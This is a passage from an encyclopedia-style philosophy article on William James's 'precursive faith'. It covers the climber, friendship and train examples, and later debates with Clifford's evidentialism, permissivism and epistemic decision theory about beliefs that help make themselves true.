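# Precursive faith: beliefs that help bring about their own truth

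## James's cases of belief that runs ahead of the evidence

Precursive faith is the American philosopher and psychologist William James's phrase for trust or belief that comes before the fact it helps to bring about. His best-known example is a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a dangerous leap. The climber has never made such a jump and has no evidence that he can. If he feels confident, the confidence steadies his feet and he gets across. If he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, then jumps in despair and falls. Either attitude turns out to be correct, but only confidence saves his life. James concluded in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897) that the wise course here is to believe what one wants to be true, because the belief is one of the conditions of its coming true.

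James told the story in an 1880 talk at Harvard, which became the second half of his essay "The Sentiment of Rationality", and again in 1895 in "Is Life Worth Living?". The phrase "precursive faith" comes from a third essay, "The Will to Believe" of 1896, which uses social examples of people making friends, people looking for advancement, and passengers on a train. James's opponent throughout was the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford, who had argued that it is always wrong to believe anything without enough evidence.

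### Belief, credence and Clifford's rule

A person can believe a statement, disbelieve it or suspend judgment on it. McGrath points out in *Being Neutral* that suspending judgment is more than having no attitude. A rock, for example, has no opinion about tomorrow's weather, but it has not suspended judgment. Philosophers also use the term "credence" for a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads.

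James made fun of the idea of an intellect that settles each question by its probability, and he measured belief by willingness to act. He defined faith as readiness to act in a cause whose success is not guaranteed in advance, and he took it to be the same quality that people call courage in practical affairs. James describes his climber as sure he will land safely, but his definition also covers a climber who jumps because he puts his chances at 0.6 and thinks them better than his chances on the ledge.

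Clifford's standard example, from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), is a shipowner about to send an emigrant ship to sea. The owner knows that she is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs, and he has begun to wonder whether she is seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself how many voyages she has survived, trusts in Providence, and talks himself into sincerely believing that she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance. Clifford held the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths, and thought he would have been just as guilty had the ship arrived safely, because the wrong lay in how he came by his belief. From this and a similar case, Clifford drew the general rule that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." His reasons were largely moral. Clifford thought that a person who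 believes for the sake of comfort weakens his habit of testing things and makes his neighbours careless about telling him the truth. Philosophers now use "evidentialism" for the broader view behind the rule, that what one may believe depends on evidence alone.

The shipowner's confidence did not make his ship safer. If anything it did harm, because a man who is sure of his ship does not have it inspected. The climber's confidence helps him make the leap, and James thought that this difference exempted the climber from Clifford's rule.

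Clifford allowed acting without belief. He wrote that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not yet justify belief, because acting gets them the evidence that may justify belief later. By this standard the climber may jump, but he may not believe beforehand that he will make it. James's objection then depends on a psychological question, whether a climber who has decided to jump but keeps an open mind about the landing can jump as well as one who is sure. James assumed that he cannot. If he can, the example does not count against Clifford.

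James also had a more general answer to Clifford, which does not depend on beliefs that affect their own truth. Anyone who wants knowledge aims both to gain truth and to avoid error, and these aims can conflict. Clifford put avoiding error first. James thought this ranking expressed a private horror of being duped, which was one passion among others, and that worse things could happen to a person. He restricted the right to believe to choices he called genuine options, which are live, forced and momentous. An option is live if both alternatives strike the person as real possibilities, forced if the person cannot avoid choosing, and momentous if the opportunity is unique and the stakes are high. *The Will to Believe* (1896) argues that when the evidence cannot decide a genuine option, our "passional nature" may decide it and must, since leaving the question open is also a decision and carries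 its own risk of missing the truth. The climber's choice is clearly a genuine option, because he can picture both outcomes, cannot escape the choice by staying put, and gets only one try.

### The leap, the friend and the train

In the leap, the climber believes that he will land safely. The belief works through his own body within seconds, and nobody else's opinion plays a part. James was not consistent about how much the belief accomplishes. In "The Sentiment of Rationality", confidence lets the climber do what would "perhaps have been impossible" without it. In "Is Life Worth Living?", James drops the "perhaps" and says that a climber who refuses to believe will certainly perish, and that his trust or mistrust determines which of two possible universes becomes real. The earlier wording is easier to accept, because nervous people sometimes clear a gap and a gust of wind can bring down a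 confident jumper.

The later essay moves from the leap to the question of whether life is worth living, where the belief works through effort and endurance over years. James had already set out the reasoning in a small formula. M is the whole world apart from one thinker's reaction to it, and x is that reaction and its results, so the truth about the world as a whole is a truth about M + x. Suppose two people face the same painful facts M, and one gives up in disgust while the other fights back and finds some joy in the fight. The first person's x makes the total as bleak as he took it to be, while the second person's x can make it good. James answered the objection that one person's x is tiny compared with M by saying that a small addition can reverse the meaning of a large whole, as the word "not" reverses a long sentence. That seems right about a single life, in which the person's own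 attitude matters a great deal. It is less convincing about the universe, and James conceded that verifying answers to questions of that size would take the experience of the entire human race.

In James's friendship example, the question is "Do you like me or not?" I believe that you do, so I meet you half-way and show trust, and you warm to me in return. If I hold back until I have proof, James put it at ten to one that your liking never comes. He added two cases of the same kind. A suitor wins a woman by refusing to accept that she might not love him. A man seeking a promotion or an appointment treats the post as already within reach, gives up other things for it, and takes risks in the expectation of getting it. The people above him see this and respond to it as a kind of claim.

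In all of these cases the believer's own faith matters at the start, but the outcome depends on someone else. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, places the confident agent's belief among those that make themselves true through other people's psychology, because others recognise the belief and react to it. This can happen only if the believer shows some sign of the belief. If I believed that you liked me and gave no sign of it, my belief would have no effect on you, and if I could act convincingly as though I believed it, you might like me just as well. So the social cases give weaker support than the leap does to the claim that one needs to believe, and not just behave warmly. Aikin and Talisse, two recent defenders of Clifford, make this objection to James, arguing that one can be friendly to a person without believing that the person is already a friend.

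In James's train example, a few robbers can loot a whole carriage of individually brave passengers because the robbers count on one another, while each passenger expects that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone backs him up. James wrote that if the passengers believed the whole carriage would rise together, each would rise, and nobody would even attempt to rob trains. He thought the same holds for governments, armies, commercial systems, ships, colleges and athletic teams. Each member does his part because he trusts the others to do theirs, and without this "precursive faith in one another" nothing gets done or even tried.

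Each passenger's belief here is about the others, and no single passenger's belief can make it true. A passenger who is alone in his faith stands up and gets shot. Enough of the passengers must share the belief, which is why later writers treat situations like this as games between several players. James also treats two separate effects as one. Passengers who trust each other will resist, and robbers who expect resistance will stay at home. The second effect requires the robbers to know or guess what the passengers believe. The robbers have precursive faith too, and the robbery succeeds only because of it.

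### When a belief makes its own truth

James did not extend this reasoning to every fact. He wrote that our wishes cannot change the movements of the stars or the events of the past, and that preference can only cloud our judgment of them. In dealing with nature we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth". Magnus (2020), in *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism*, adopts two terms for this distinction from the James scholar James Campbell. In a contribution case, such as the leap, the belief helps cause the thing believed. In a recording case, such as the shipowner's belief about his hull, the belief is meant to record something that holds independently of it.

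A belief's efficacy, or "doxastic efficacy", is its power to change the chance that its content is true. Magnus applies the term to a belief that makes its content true or more probable.

In James's account, success often depends on the energy with which a person acts, and that energy depends on his faith that he will not fail. Wanting the result contributes only through that faith. This part of James's argument applies only where belief helps bring about the fact in this way, a limit that many of his critics have overlooked. *The Will, the Will to Believe, and William James* (Koopman, 2017) collects more than a century of complaints that James was defending wishful thinking. One of the more scornful came from Gerald Myers, otherwise a sympathetic reader, who took James to hold that our wanting the world to be a certain way makes it so.

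Beliefs vary in how much they help bring about their own truth, and some writers distinguish the most effective ones. Antill reserves "self-fulfilling" for a belief that is enough to make its content true, given who holds it and in what circumstances. A belief that only raises the chance of its own truth is partly self-fulfilling. A patient's belief that she will recover may improve her chances, but it brings about recovery only if she is otherwise healthy enough. A tennis player who is barely outmatched may win because she believes she will, but against a much stronger opponent the same belief improves her play and she still loses. Timing matters too, since the belief may be enough for her to win if she holds it during the match but have no effect if she holds it only beforehand.

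By this standard most of James's examples are partly self-fulfilling at best. Wind or loose rock could make a confident climber's leap fail, the friend may not respond, and the employer may prefer somebody else. If everyone in the carriage trusts everyone else, their belief nearly guarantees the result, but one passenger's belief alone changes the odds very little. Jackman observes in *Was William James an Evidentialist?* that James generally describes confidence as making success more likely, and sometimes as necessary for it, but never as making it close to certain. This matters for whether the climber's belief could count as its own evidence.

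Antill's definition of a self-fulfilling belief requires the content to be true in virtue of the person's believing it. It is not enough that the sentence "if I believe it, it is true" holds. For example, if a woman never forms an opinion about the time without looking at her accurate watch, then whenever she believes that it is noon, it is noon, but her belief does not make it noon. Antill explains that such a conditional can hold for two opposite reasons: the belief may follow the fact, because the person is good at finding out the truth, or the fact may follow the belief. The belief is self-fulfilling only in the second case.

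James took for granted that the job-seeker's confidence wins over employers. But strong candidates often know that they are strong, so ability could produce both the confidence and the offer. Either explanation would account for confident applicants usually getting the post, and James gave no evidence against the second.

A philosopher might object that such an attitude cannot be a belief, since beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit desires and intentions. Antill answers with an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective's record has butter on it instead, the mistake is in the record. Antill argues that what makes an attitude a belief is that, like the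 detective's record, it counts as mistaken when it fails to match the facts. A belief can also help cause the facts it has to match. If the climber believes that he will land and then falls, his belief was false, even if it helped get him to jump.

In the pure form of the leap, the climber survives if he believes he will and dies if he does not, so he will be right either way. By contrast, someone who disbelieves that two and two make four is wrong. Truth alone gives the climber no reason to prefer one belief to the other, and James based the preference on what the climber wants.

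### From the climber to God

James presented "The Will to Believe" as a defence of religious faith, and he used the examples of the friend and the train to lead up to that defence. He then imagined a listener complaining that these are "childish human cases" with no bearing on cosmic questions. The complaint has force because a God of the usual kind would exist whether or not anyone believed in him, which makes this a recording case by the standard James applied to the stars.

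For the most part James did not claim otherwise. His religious argument in that essay rests on the forced option: a person who waits for proof loses the benefits of religion, if it is true, as surely as a person who rejects it. He also compared the sceptic to a man who will not believe anyone's word without proof and so cuts himself off from good company. If the universe is personal, James suggested, the evidence might stay hidden from anyone who did not make the first advance. In that comparison belief affects what the believer can learn, but not whether God exists. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* presents James's essay as perhaps the best-known argument of yet another type, which recommends a belief for benefits that come whether or not the belief is true.

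James went further only once, in "Is Life Worth Living?". He argued there that faith in an unseen spiritual world can inspire the patience and effort that make this world good. On this account, the faith helps make it true that life here is good, but not that the unseen world exists. James recognized this gap and asked whether faith in the unseen world might verify itself in the same way. He answered "Who knows?" and suggested that God may "draw vital strength" from human fidelity, but he gave no evidence for this.

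Jackman thinks that the religious argument was never meant to depend on belief helping to make itself true. If James had allowed people to believe in God only where God's existence depended on their believing, he would have given would-be believers very little comfort. On Jackman's reading, James defended belief in two overlapping groups of cases, those where belief helps to create the fact and those where the evidence cannot settle a genuine option, and belonging to either group is enough. Magnus also finds two independent arguments in the essay, and adds that they allow different reasons for believing. When belief helps to produce the outcome, the goodness of the outcome can count in favour of believing, as the climber's survival does. When belief has no effect on the fact, the goodness of the fact is irrelevant, and one may weigh only what would be gained or lost by believing it if it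 were true and if it were false. A reader can therefore accept everything James wrote about the climber and the passengers without being persuaded by his argument about God.

### The dispute over friendship

Aikin and Talisse find the friendship and courtship passages "more than a little slimy". A stalker could use James's words to defend his intrusions, saying that the woman he follows simply must love him. They point out that a man sometimes has no evidence that a woman is interested because she is not interested. To make friends, they recommend becoming the sort of person others have reason to like.

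Magnus first replies that James needs only one permissible exception to refute Clifford's rule, since the rule covers every belief. James can therefore agree that the stalker's belief is inexcusable. Magnus offers an ordinary exception, in which one partner says "I love you" some while before the other is ready to say it back. For a time the signs are ambiguous, and the relationship might not survive that time if the first partner did not believe in it. Evidence comes in later, and if it counts against the relationship, there is a point past which continuing to believe is obtuse.

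Magnus then considers a subtler defence of Clifford, that people who make overtures of friendship do not believe what James says they believe. On this view, they believe "this person is a promising friend" rather than "this person will become my friend". A promising friend, or in Magnus's term a "friend-apt" person, has more potential as a friend than most people. This potential is a disposition that a person has or lacks before anyone approaches them. If I believe someone has it, I may invite her to dinner and we may become friends, but my belief did not create her potential. Magnus compares this to a chemist who believes that gold dissolves in aqua regia, a mixture of strong acids. The belief helps him dissolve a lump of gold, but the gold was already soluble in the acid.

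Magnus accepts the distinction but denies that it saves Clifford's view. We have to choose whom to spend time with, and we usually do so on a hunch that another observer need not share. The belief that someone is a promising friend does not help make itself true, but people still hold it before the evidence is in, and a life without any such beliefs would be a poor one. He sees the same structure in science. In the early 1980s the physician Barry Marshall believed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, caused peptic ulcers, although experiments on piglets had shown no effect and his colleagues were unconvinced. He swallowed a vial of the bacteria and fell ill, and he eventually shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Marshall's belief led him to do the research but had no influence on what causes ulcers.

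The reply succeeds logically, provided that a hunch of this kind really is a belief and not just a readiness to try, which Clifford would have permitted. But it does little to relieve Aikin and Talisse's discomfort, because James's suitor wrongly treats a fact about the woman as if it were his to make. Magnus's distinction explains the error. Warmth and trust can help turn a promising friend into an actual one, but they cannot make an unpromising person promising, and a man who keeps insisting after a clear refusal is likely to lower whatever chance he had. Magnus also remarks that believing a belief to be efficacious need not help make it so. To learn whether one is in a contribution case, one has to look at how the situation works, and the ordinary demand for evidence applies to that inquiry.

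The leap divides in the same way. The width of the gap and the strength of the climber's legs determine whether he can reach the far side, and his opinion changes neither. If he can, his success may still depend on his nerve. James's advice applies to that second case, and a climber who followed it at a ten-metre gap would fall however sure he was.

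## Whether a self-fulfilling belief already has enough evidence

Some of Clifford's defenders, including Aikin and Talisse, agree with James that the climber should believe he will make the leap, but deny that this breaks Clifford's rule. Suppose the climber knows that confidence gets people across gaps like this one. Once he knows that he is confident too, they argue, he has enough evidence that he will land safely, which is all Clifford asked for. Magnus calls this the "extra evidence view" and also finds versions of it in the philosophers Allen Wood and Cheryl Misak.

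Aikin and Talisse add the condition that the climber must know that confidence helps. In their view, a climber who is confident without realising this has no right to his belief. Magnus thinks this condition is hard to reconcile with their own remark that no norm of belief should override a reliable way of saving one's life. Confidence helps a climber just as reliably if he has never thought about how it works.

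The reply is hard to fault as a defence of a belief that someone already holds. An onlooker who can see that the climber is confident, and who knows that confident climbers get across, has very good evidence that this one will. Once he is confident, the climber can reason about himself in the same way. But Clifford condemned the shipowner for how he formed his belief, and the climber does not have this evidence until he has formed his.

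### Evidence that comes too late

Magnus's main objection is about the moment when the climber forms his belief. Before then, the climber has evidence that he will land if he believes he will, and fall if he believes he will fall, but no evidence about which will happen. The onlooker is in the same position, since he can predict that the climber's belief will turn out true but not whether the climber will live. The missing evidence is the belief itself, which does not exist until the climber forms it, so he cannot form it in response to that evidence. Magnus concludes that the climber chooses what to believe, and that Aikin and Talisse mistake this choice for a response to evidence.

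Magnus also thinks that a belief is an unstable kind of evidence for itself. Suppose a forecaster is good at her job and knows it. When she believes that it will rain, it usually does, although her belief has no effect on the weather. If the climber may cite his belief in support of itself, then the forecaster could apparently count her expectation of rain as a further reason to expect it, and anyone could do the same with any belief.

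This second objection is weaker than the first. The forecaster's belief only reflects evidence she has already used, so treating it as further evidence would count the same evidence twice, whereas the climber's belief is a new fact that changes what will happen. Magnus considers a similar defence and answers it by returning to the first objection. Even if the climber knows his belief will cause the outcome, both outcomes are still open until he believes something.

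The objection about timing does not apply to a climber who can predict his own confidence. Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, distinguish people who know what they will believe from people who do not, and they see no difficulty about the first group. A climber who has jumped a dozen similar gaps, and whose doubts vanished each time he started his run, has ordinary evidence that he will be confident again and will land. An evidentialist can therefore let him believe in advance that he will land. James's climber has never made such a jump, so he has no track record to go on.

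### The billionaire and the demon's coin

Philosophers have invented cases that raise the puzzle of what you should believe without the complications of nerves and muscles. In one of Antill's, an eccentric billionaire makes you a credible offer of a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. In another, by Morten Dahlback, a powerful demon who never lies says that he will ask you to form a belief about how a coin will land. He will then read your mind, flip the coin, and make it land whichever way you believe it will.

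In the demon's game, you will be right whichever side you pick. His promise is perfect evidence that your belief will be true, but no evidence that the coin will land heads. As in the leap, truth alone gives you no reason to pick one side over the other. The billionaire's offer is much the same for someone with no other way to make a fortune. Whether she believes that she will be a millionaire or that she won't, she will be right. Antill traces the difficulty to a common picture of reasoning about facts, in which we follow the evidence to a fact that holds whatever we think, whereas in these cases there is no such fact to find.

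Tal and Silva treat the two cases as alike, but the cases differ in what happens to a person who suspends judgment. In the billionaire's case, someone who suspends judgment about becoming a millionaire gets no money. The demon has promised nothing about a person who suspends judgment, so for her the coin presumably falls like any other, and she can reasonably go on suspending judgment. James's climber is in a case like the billionaire's, because doubt alone is enough to make him fall.

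In cases like the billionaire's, a person who does not yet believe seems bound to expect failure. Suppose the woman at the door has not made up her mind and decides to follow the evidence. She knows that she will become a millionaire only if she believes she will, and she notices that she does not believe it. As things stand, then, the evidence supports believing that she will not. She forms that belief, the billionaire leaves, and her belief turns out to be true. A climber who reasons this way comes to expect a fall and then falls, though each step of his reasoning looks sound. If either of them had started out confident, the evidence would have supported staying confident.

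The argument has two weak points. First, it works only if the person cannot succeed without the belief, and Antill's definition of a self-fulfilling belief does not require that. Antill imagines a person with enough business sense to make a million dollars whatever she believes, and such a person learns nothing about her prospects from her doubts. Second, the argument relies on a present lack of belief as a sign of what the person will believe when she acts. If a climber does not know whether he will be confident by the time he jumps, his evidence does not settle whether he will make it.

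Pruss (2018), in *Evidentialism, and self-defeating and self-guaranteeing beliefs*, removes the second weakness by giving the climber a record of practice jumps in safer places. Seven times out of ten he failed to make himself believe that he would clear the gap, and failed to clear it. The other three times he managed both. This record is evidence, though not conclusive, that he will doubt himself and fall. If he comes to believe that he will make the jump, he does so against the evidence. But he knows that he will make it if he believes he will, so as soon as he believes it he is in a position to know it. Pruss finds nothing to criticise in how the climber formed his belief, because the climber now knows something he did not know before. If Clifford's rule covers the forming of beliefs, it would have forbidden him to form this one, and so kept him from gaining that knowledge.

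### Whether one may believe whatever would be true

Pruss suggests changing the rule so that a person may believe something if and only if the evidence indicates that it is true if she believes it. This changes nothing for most beliefs, such as the belief that it will rain, because holding them does not affect whether they are true. The new rule allows the climber to be confident. It also covers the opposite case, in which believing something makes it false. Suppose a jeweller cuts diamonds well only when she does not expect to succeed, because confidence makes her careless. Her good record may be evidence that her next cut will go well, but Pruss's rule forbids her to believe that it will, since she would then spoil the stone.

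Raleigh (2015), in *Another Argument Against Uniqueness*, relies on one half of this rule. Roughly, a person may believe something if she knows that her belief in it would be true. Raleigh uses this principle to argue against uniqueness, the thesis that a given body of evidence allows at most one rational attitude to any statement. The opposing view, permissivism, is that the same evidence can allow more than one. Raleigh's examples are propositions he calls "Safespot", which are certain to be true if the person takes a particular attitude to them. In the case of the demon's coin, you know that a belief in heads would be true and that a belief in tails would be too, so you may believe either. Your evidence is the same whichever you believe, so it allows two opposite beliefs.

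Drake (2017), in *Doxastic permissiveness and the promise of truth*, argues against uniqueness by challenging a principle that its defenders would naturally accept. The principle is that a person who has equally good reason to believe a statement and to believe its opposite must suspend judgment. Drake agrees with defenders of uniqueness about easy cases, such as a woman who hears a forecast of wind and light rain before she leaves for work and should believe that the roads will be wet. But Drake also describes a case in which a person has equal reason on both sides and no duty to suspend judgment, because doing so would mean passing up a true belief that she could be sure of having.

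These arguments make both the climber's confidence and his despair permissible, which is less than James wanted. James favors confidence because the climber wants to live, but that wish plays no role in Raleigh's principle or Drake's case.

A defender of uniqueness could also reply that rules about evidence do not apply to self-fulfilling beliefs, because the rules exist to help people discover facts that do not depend on what they think. An example in Willard-Kyle's *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility* counts against limiting the rules in this way. The belief "I am thinking" helps make itself true, yet it is one of the best examples of a belief that a person is entitled to hold.

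Willard-Kyle nevertheless shows that Raleigh's principle is too generous. He argues against a more cautious principle, that a person may believe something if she knows she could not be wrong in believing it. Descartes seems to have relied on something like this when he concluded that he existed. Raleigh's principle covers every case that the cautious one does, and others, so if the cautious principle fails, Raleigh's does too.

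The counterexample involves beliefs about one's own beliefs. Willard-Kyle calls a belief "besmirched" if it has any flaw as a piece of thinking, however slight. Suppose a student knows that Paris is the capital of France, has no doubts about her reasons, and then comes to believe that her belief about Paris is besmirched. She would now hold a belief while thinking badly of it, and that tension is itself a small flaw. Her new belief could not be false, because believing in the flaw would create it. If a guarantee of truth were enough, she could adopt this belief and do the same with everything else she knows. She would gain many true beliefs by needlessly spoiling good ones, which Willard-Kyle thinks she clearly should not do.

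The argument works only if a person's opinion of her beliefs makes some difference to how good they are. Denying this would mean that there is nothing even slightly wrong with a person who thinks it a disaster to believe something and goes on believing it, which Willard-Kyle finds unacceptable. He also grants that the flaw may lie in the student's beliefs as a whole rather than in the one about Paris, and he changes the example to account for this.

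Willard-Kyle still accepts some self-fulfilling beliefs. He thinks that in the demon's game one may believe either heads or tails, but he admits that he sees no easy way to separate the acceptable guaranteed truths from the bad ones. One repair would be to allow only those whose denials are certain to be false. "I exist" would pass, and the student's belief about her belief would not. But this rule would not explain why one may believe heads, since a person who believes tails will also be right. The counterexample does not count against the climber's confidence, because that confidence does no damage to his other beliefs. But the climber can no longer argue that he may be confident simply because he would be right.

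### Antill's optimistic reasons

Antill thinks that this short argument also confuses the aim of acquiring a true belief with the aim of believing what is true. The difference usually goes unnoticed, because any evidence that you would be right to believe it is raining is also evidence that it is raining. But in the demon case, you know that you would acquire a true belief whether you believed heads or tails. That knowledge cannot settle how the coin will land, or it would settle that the coin will land both ways. So it does not help someone who is trying to work out whether the coin will land heads. Antill concludes that such a person cannot answer the question by pointing out how good it would be to have one belief or the other, and that it would be wrong to try.

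He then distinguishes two easily confused sorts of reason. A pragmatic reason shows that it would be good to hold a belief, while an optimistic reason shows that it would be good if the belief were true. The billionaire's offer provides both, because the belief brings in the money and being a millionaire is pleasant. In a modified version of the demon's game, the two sorts of reason favor different beliefs. Suppose a hospital will receive a large donation if the coin lands heads, and a bystander offers you ten dollars just for believing that it will land tails. The donation is an optimistic reason to believe heads, and the ten dollars is a pragmatic reason to believe tails, though it doesn't make tails a better outcome.

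Like Clifford, Antill rejects pragmatic reasons for belief. He accepts optimistic reasons only where the believer controls the fact. Clifford's shipowner did not control whether his ship was sound, so it was wishful thinking to believe that it was because that would be good. The woman at the door does control whether she will be a millionaire, because the billionaire has made that depend on her belief. Antill argues that she can therefore decide whether she will be a millionaire, without needing to discover it. She can reason that it depends on what she now concludes, that it would be better to be a millionaire, and therefore that she will be one.

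Antill thinks this is a real inference about what is true, much like how people know what they will do by deciding to do it. The optimistic reason is then an epistemic reason, one that bears on whether the belief is true. He concludes that when a belief is self-fulfilling, a person ought to believe whatever would be best if true. If a child's expectation of a meal prompts her parent to feed her, she should expect the meal, because she is hungry. If students perform as their teacher expects, the teacher should expect them to do well.

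This theory explains why confidence is the better choice for the climber, which the permissivists leave out. It also gives a sensible result for the demon's coin. If nothing depends on how the coin lands, neither side is better, so there is no optimistic reason for either, and it is no surprise that the choice feels arbitrary.

Antill's further claim, that someone who fails to believe the best makes an epistemic mistake, is harder to accept. He defends the inference "this would be best, so it will happen" partly on the ground that it is reliable. It is reliable when the belief really is self-fulfilling, since anyone who reasons this way ends up with a true belief. But a gloomy climber who reasons "this would be worst, so it will happen" is just as reliable, because expecting to fall makes him fall. Reliability therefore does not favour the good outcome over the bad one. The goodness of an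 outcome is an ordinary reason for deciding to bring it about, which suggests that the climber is working out what to do. This is close to Magnus's view that the climber makes a choice. Antill may still be right that a single act can be both a decision and a belief, but the gloomy climber seems to have chosen badly rather than made an epistemic mistake.

The theory also covers fewer cases than James had in mind, because most of his examples are only partly self-fulfilling. The climber can decide to be steady, but his success also depends on whether the rock holds.

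### Evidence about what one could know

Tal and Silva begin with beliefs that make themselves false. In an example they adapt from the medieval philosopher John Buridan, Galileo considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". The sentence is false if he believes it and true if he does not. Galileo knows that he does not currently believe it, so he has conclusive evidence that it is true, but believing it on that evidence would make it false. Earl Conee, one of the best-known modern evidentialists, held that Galileo should suspend judgment. Conee argued that a person can have evidence that establishes a statement without having good grounds for accepting it, because good grounds require that accepting it could give her knowledge. Galileo can see that accepting this sentence could not give him knowledge.

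Tal and Silva construct a knowledge-based evidentialism from Conee's remarks. It says that believing something is rational if and only if one's evidence strongly supports it and one is in a position to know it. A second version weakens the second condition, requiring only that it not be rational for the person to believe she is not in a position to know. This allows for reasonable beliefs that turn out to be false. Both versions give the right result for Galileo, because he is not in a position to know the sentence and can tell that he is not.

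The billionaire's offer is a problem for both. If the woman's evidence already supports the view that she will be a millionaire, she may believe it, and if it supports the opposite, she may believe that. But if the evidence is evenly balanced, the first condition fails for both beliefs, so she must suspend judgment. Once she does, she can see that she does not believe she will be a millionaire, and therefore that she will not be one. She must then immediately stop suspending judgment and believe that she will not be a millionaire, which she can continue to believe.

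Tal and Silva consider this a serious drawback, because philosophers had made the same objection to the simplest form of evidentialism, on which it is rational to believe whatever one's total evidence strongly supports. Under that simple rule, Galileo may believe his sentence but must drop the belief as soon as he has it. The knowledge-based rule puts the woman at the door in much the same position with her suspended judgment. Galileo may seem worse off, since dropping the belief makes the sentence true again, and he could keep adopting and dropping it forever. Tal and Silva doubt that this is irrational, though it may be tiresome, and compare it to revising one's beliefs as the weather changes. They also describe a case with degrees of belief in which their own rule would require a very long series of revisions. They conclude that anyone who can accept attitudes that must be abandoned at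 once has no reason to give up the simpler rule. James's climber faces a more pressing problem. If his evidence is balanced, the knowledge-based rule leads him first to doubt and then to believe that he will fall.

To avoid these costs, Tal and Silva consider dropping the first condition, so that it is rational to believe something if and only if one's evidence puts one in a position to know it. The demon's promise does this for heads, even though it does not make heads any more likely than tails. You may therefore believe heads, or believe tails instead. Galileo still may not believe his sentence. Tal and Silva argue that this view counts as evidentialism because evidence about what one could come to know guides the forming of the belief. Ordinary evidence about what is likely, which now includes the fact that one holds the belief, then supports keeping it. Aikin and Talisse's reply to James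 is correct about the evidence for keeping a belief but leaves out the evidence that guides forming it.

The simplified rule makes every false belief irrational, even one held by a careful person whom an expert forger has deceived. The looser version allows reasonable mistakes, but it implies that a one-year-old could rationally believe anything. She has no concept of knowledge, so it can never be rational for her to believe that she is not in a position to know something. Even if philosophers could repair these faults, the climber's question would remain, because he is equally in a position to know that he will land and to know that he will fall.

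### How strictly belief must follow evidence

In *Must Beliefs and Evidence Agree?*, Stapleford and Jackson (2026) debate how much freedom evidence leaves people in what they believe. Both give evidence priority. Stapleford argues that any discrepancy between people's beliefs and what their evidence supports is an error they should correct. By this standard, a climber who talks himself into confidence when his evidence is balanced makes an error, but a very brief one. As soon as he is confident and knows how confidence affects his chances, his belief agrees with his evidence again. The same would be true if he had talked himself into despair. Stapleford's standard therefore gives no grounds for criticizing the belief the climber ends up with, only the step he took to reach it.

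Jackson takes a more permissive view in *Permissivist Evidentialism*, holding that evidence alone settles which attitudes are rational but sometimes leaves more than one. A juror might have to weigh a possibly manipulated eyewitness, DNA in the victim's car, police with a motive to frame the accused, and a serial killer who was in the area. Jackson thinks this juror could reasonably believe the accused guilty, suspend judgment, or believe that the serial killer did it. When evidence leaves several attitudes open, practical and moral considerations may decide between them. She adds that one can read James as an evidentialist of this kind, whose disagreement with Clifford was mostly about permissivism.

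Jackson says that a permissivist can still require suspended judgment where the evidence is exactly balanced, as it is before the toss of a fair coin. Someone who applied that requirement to the demon's coin would have to reject Raleigh's and Drake's arguments, unless the demon's promise counts as breaking the balance. The climber has a better case because what he knows about the gap, his legs and his nerve is mixed and hard to weigh, like the juror's evidence. If it leaves both confidence and doubt reasonable, he can choose between them based on his need to survive, without having to treat his belief as evidence for itself. But this argument helps him only if his evidence was already mixed, and it may do nothing for Pruss's climber, who failed seven of his ten practice jumps.

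## How much confidence a self-fulfilling belief can justify

Even if a climber is entitled to be confident before the evidence is in, she still has to decide how confident to be. Most of James's examples are only partly self-fulfilling, and a belief that improves someone's chances from poor to fair does not justify certainty. Let x be a person's credence, or degree of belief, that she will succeed, and let f(x) be her chance of success when she holds that credence. When the belief affects the outcome, f rises or falls with x. For a belief about tomorrow's weather, f is flat, because the chance is the same whatever she thinks.

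Suppose she knows how f works and what her own credence is. She can then calculate her chance, and if it differs from her credence, she has reason to revise her credence. But revising it changes her chance again. She can stop only at a fixed point, a credence x where f(x) = x, so that her confidence equals the chance it produces.

### Credences that match the chances they produce

Hilary Greaves adapted James's leap in her 2013 paper *Epistemic Decision Theory*. Konek and Levinstein set out her cases and do the calculations in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. In the case she calls Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and his chance of clearing it, f(x), equals his credence x that he will. Every credence is therefore a fixed point. If Bob is 30% confident, he has a 30% chance, and he has no reason to revise his opinion.

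Some of these credences nevertheless end up closer to the truth than others. A common measure of error takes the truth to be 1 if Bob lands and 0 if he falls, and squares the distance between that number and his credence. A credence of 0.7 scores 0.09 if he lands and 0.49 if he falls, and lower scores are better. Since he lands with chance x, his expected squared error is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).

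Whatever credence Bob adopts will equal his chance of success, but only certainty of success or failure is sure to match the outcome. His expected squared error is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, and zero only at 0 and 1.

In Greaves's second case, Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and she can't fake a lack of it. Her chance of promotion is f(x) = 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will be promoted. If her credence is 0.8, her chance is 0.2, but if she corrects her credence to 0.2, her chance rises to 0.8. She can leave her credence alone only at 1/2, where it equals her chance. Her expected squared error, (1 − x)³ + x³, is also lowest there. A credence of 0 would be best for her career because it guarantees the promotion, but she could not keep it once she thought about its effect. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of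 Belief*, finds a similar case in the television comedy *Arrested Development*. An out-of-work actor auditions for the part of a frightened prisoner, and he is more likely to get it if he expects not to, because his fear will be real.

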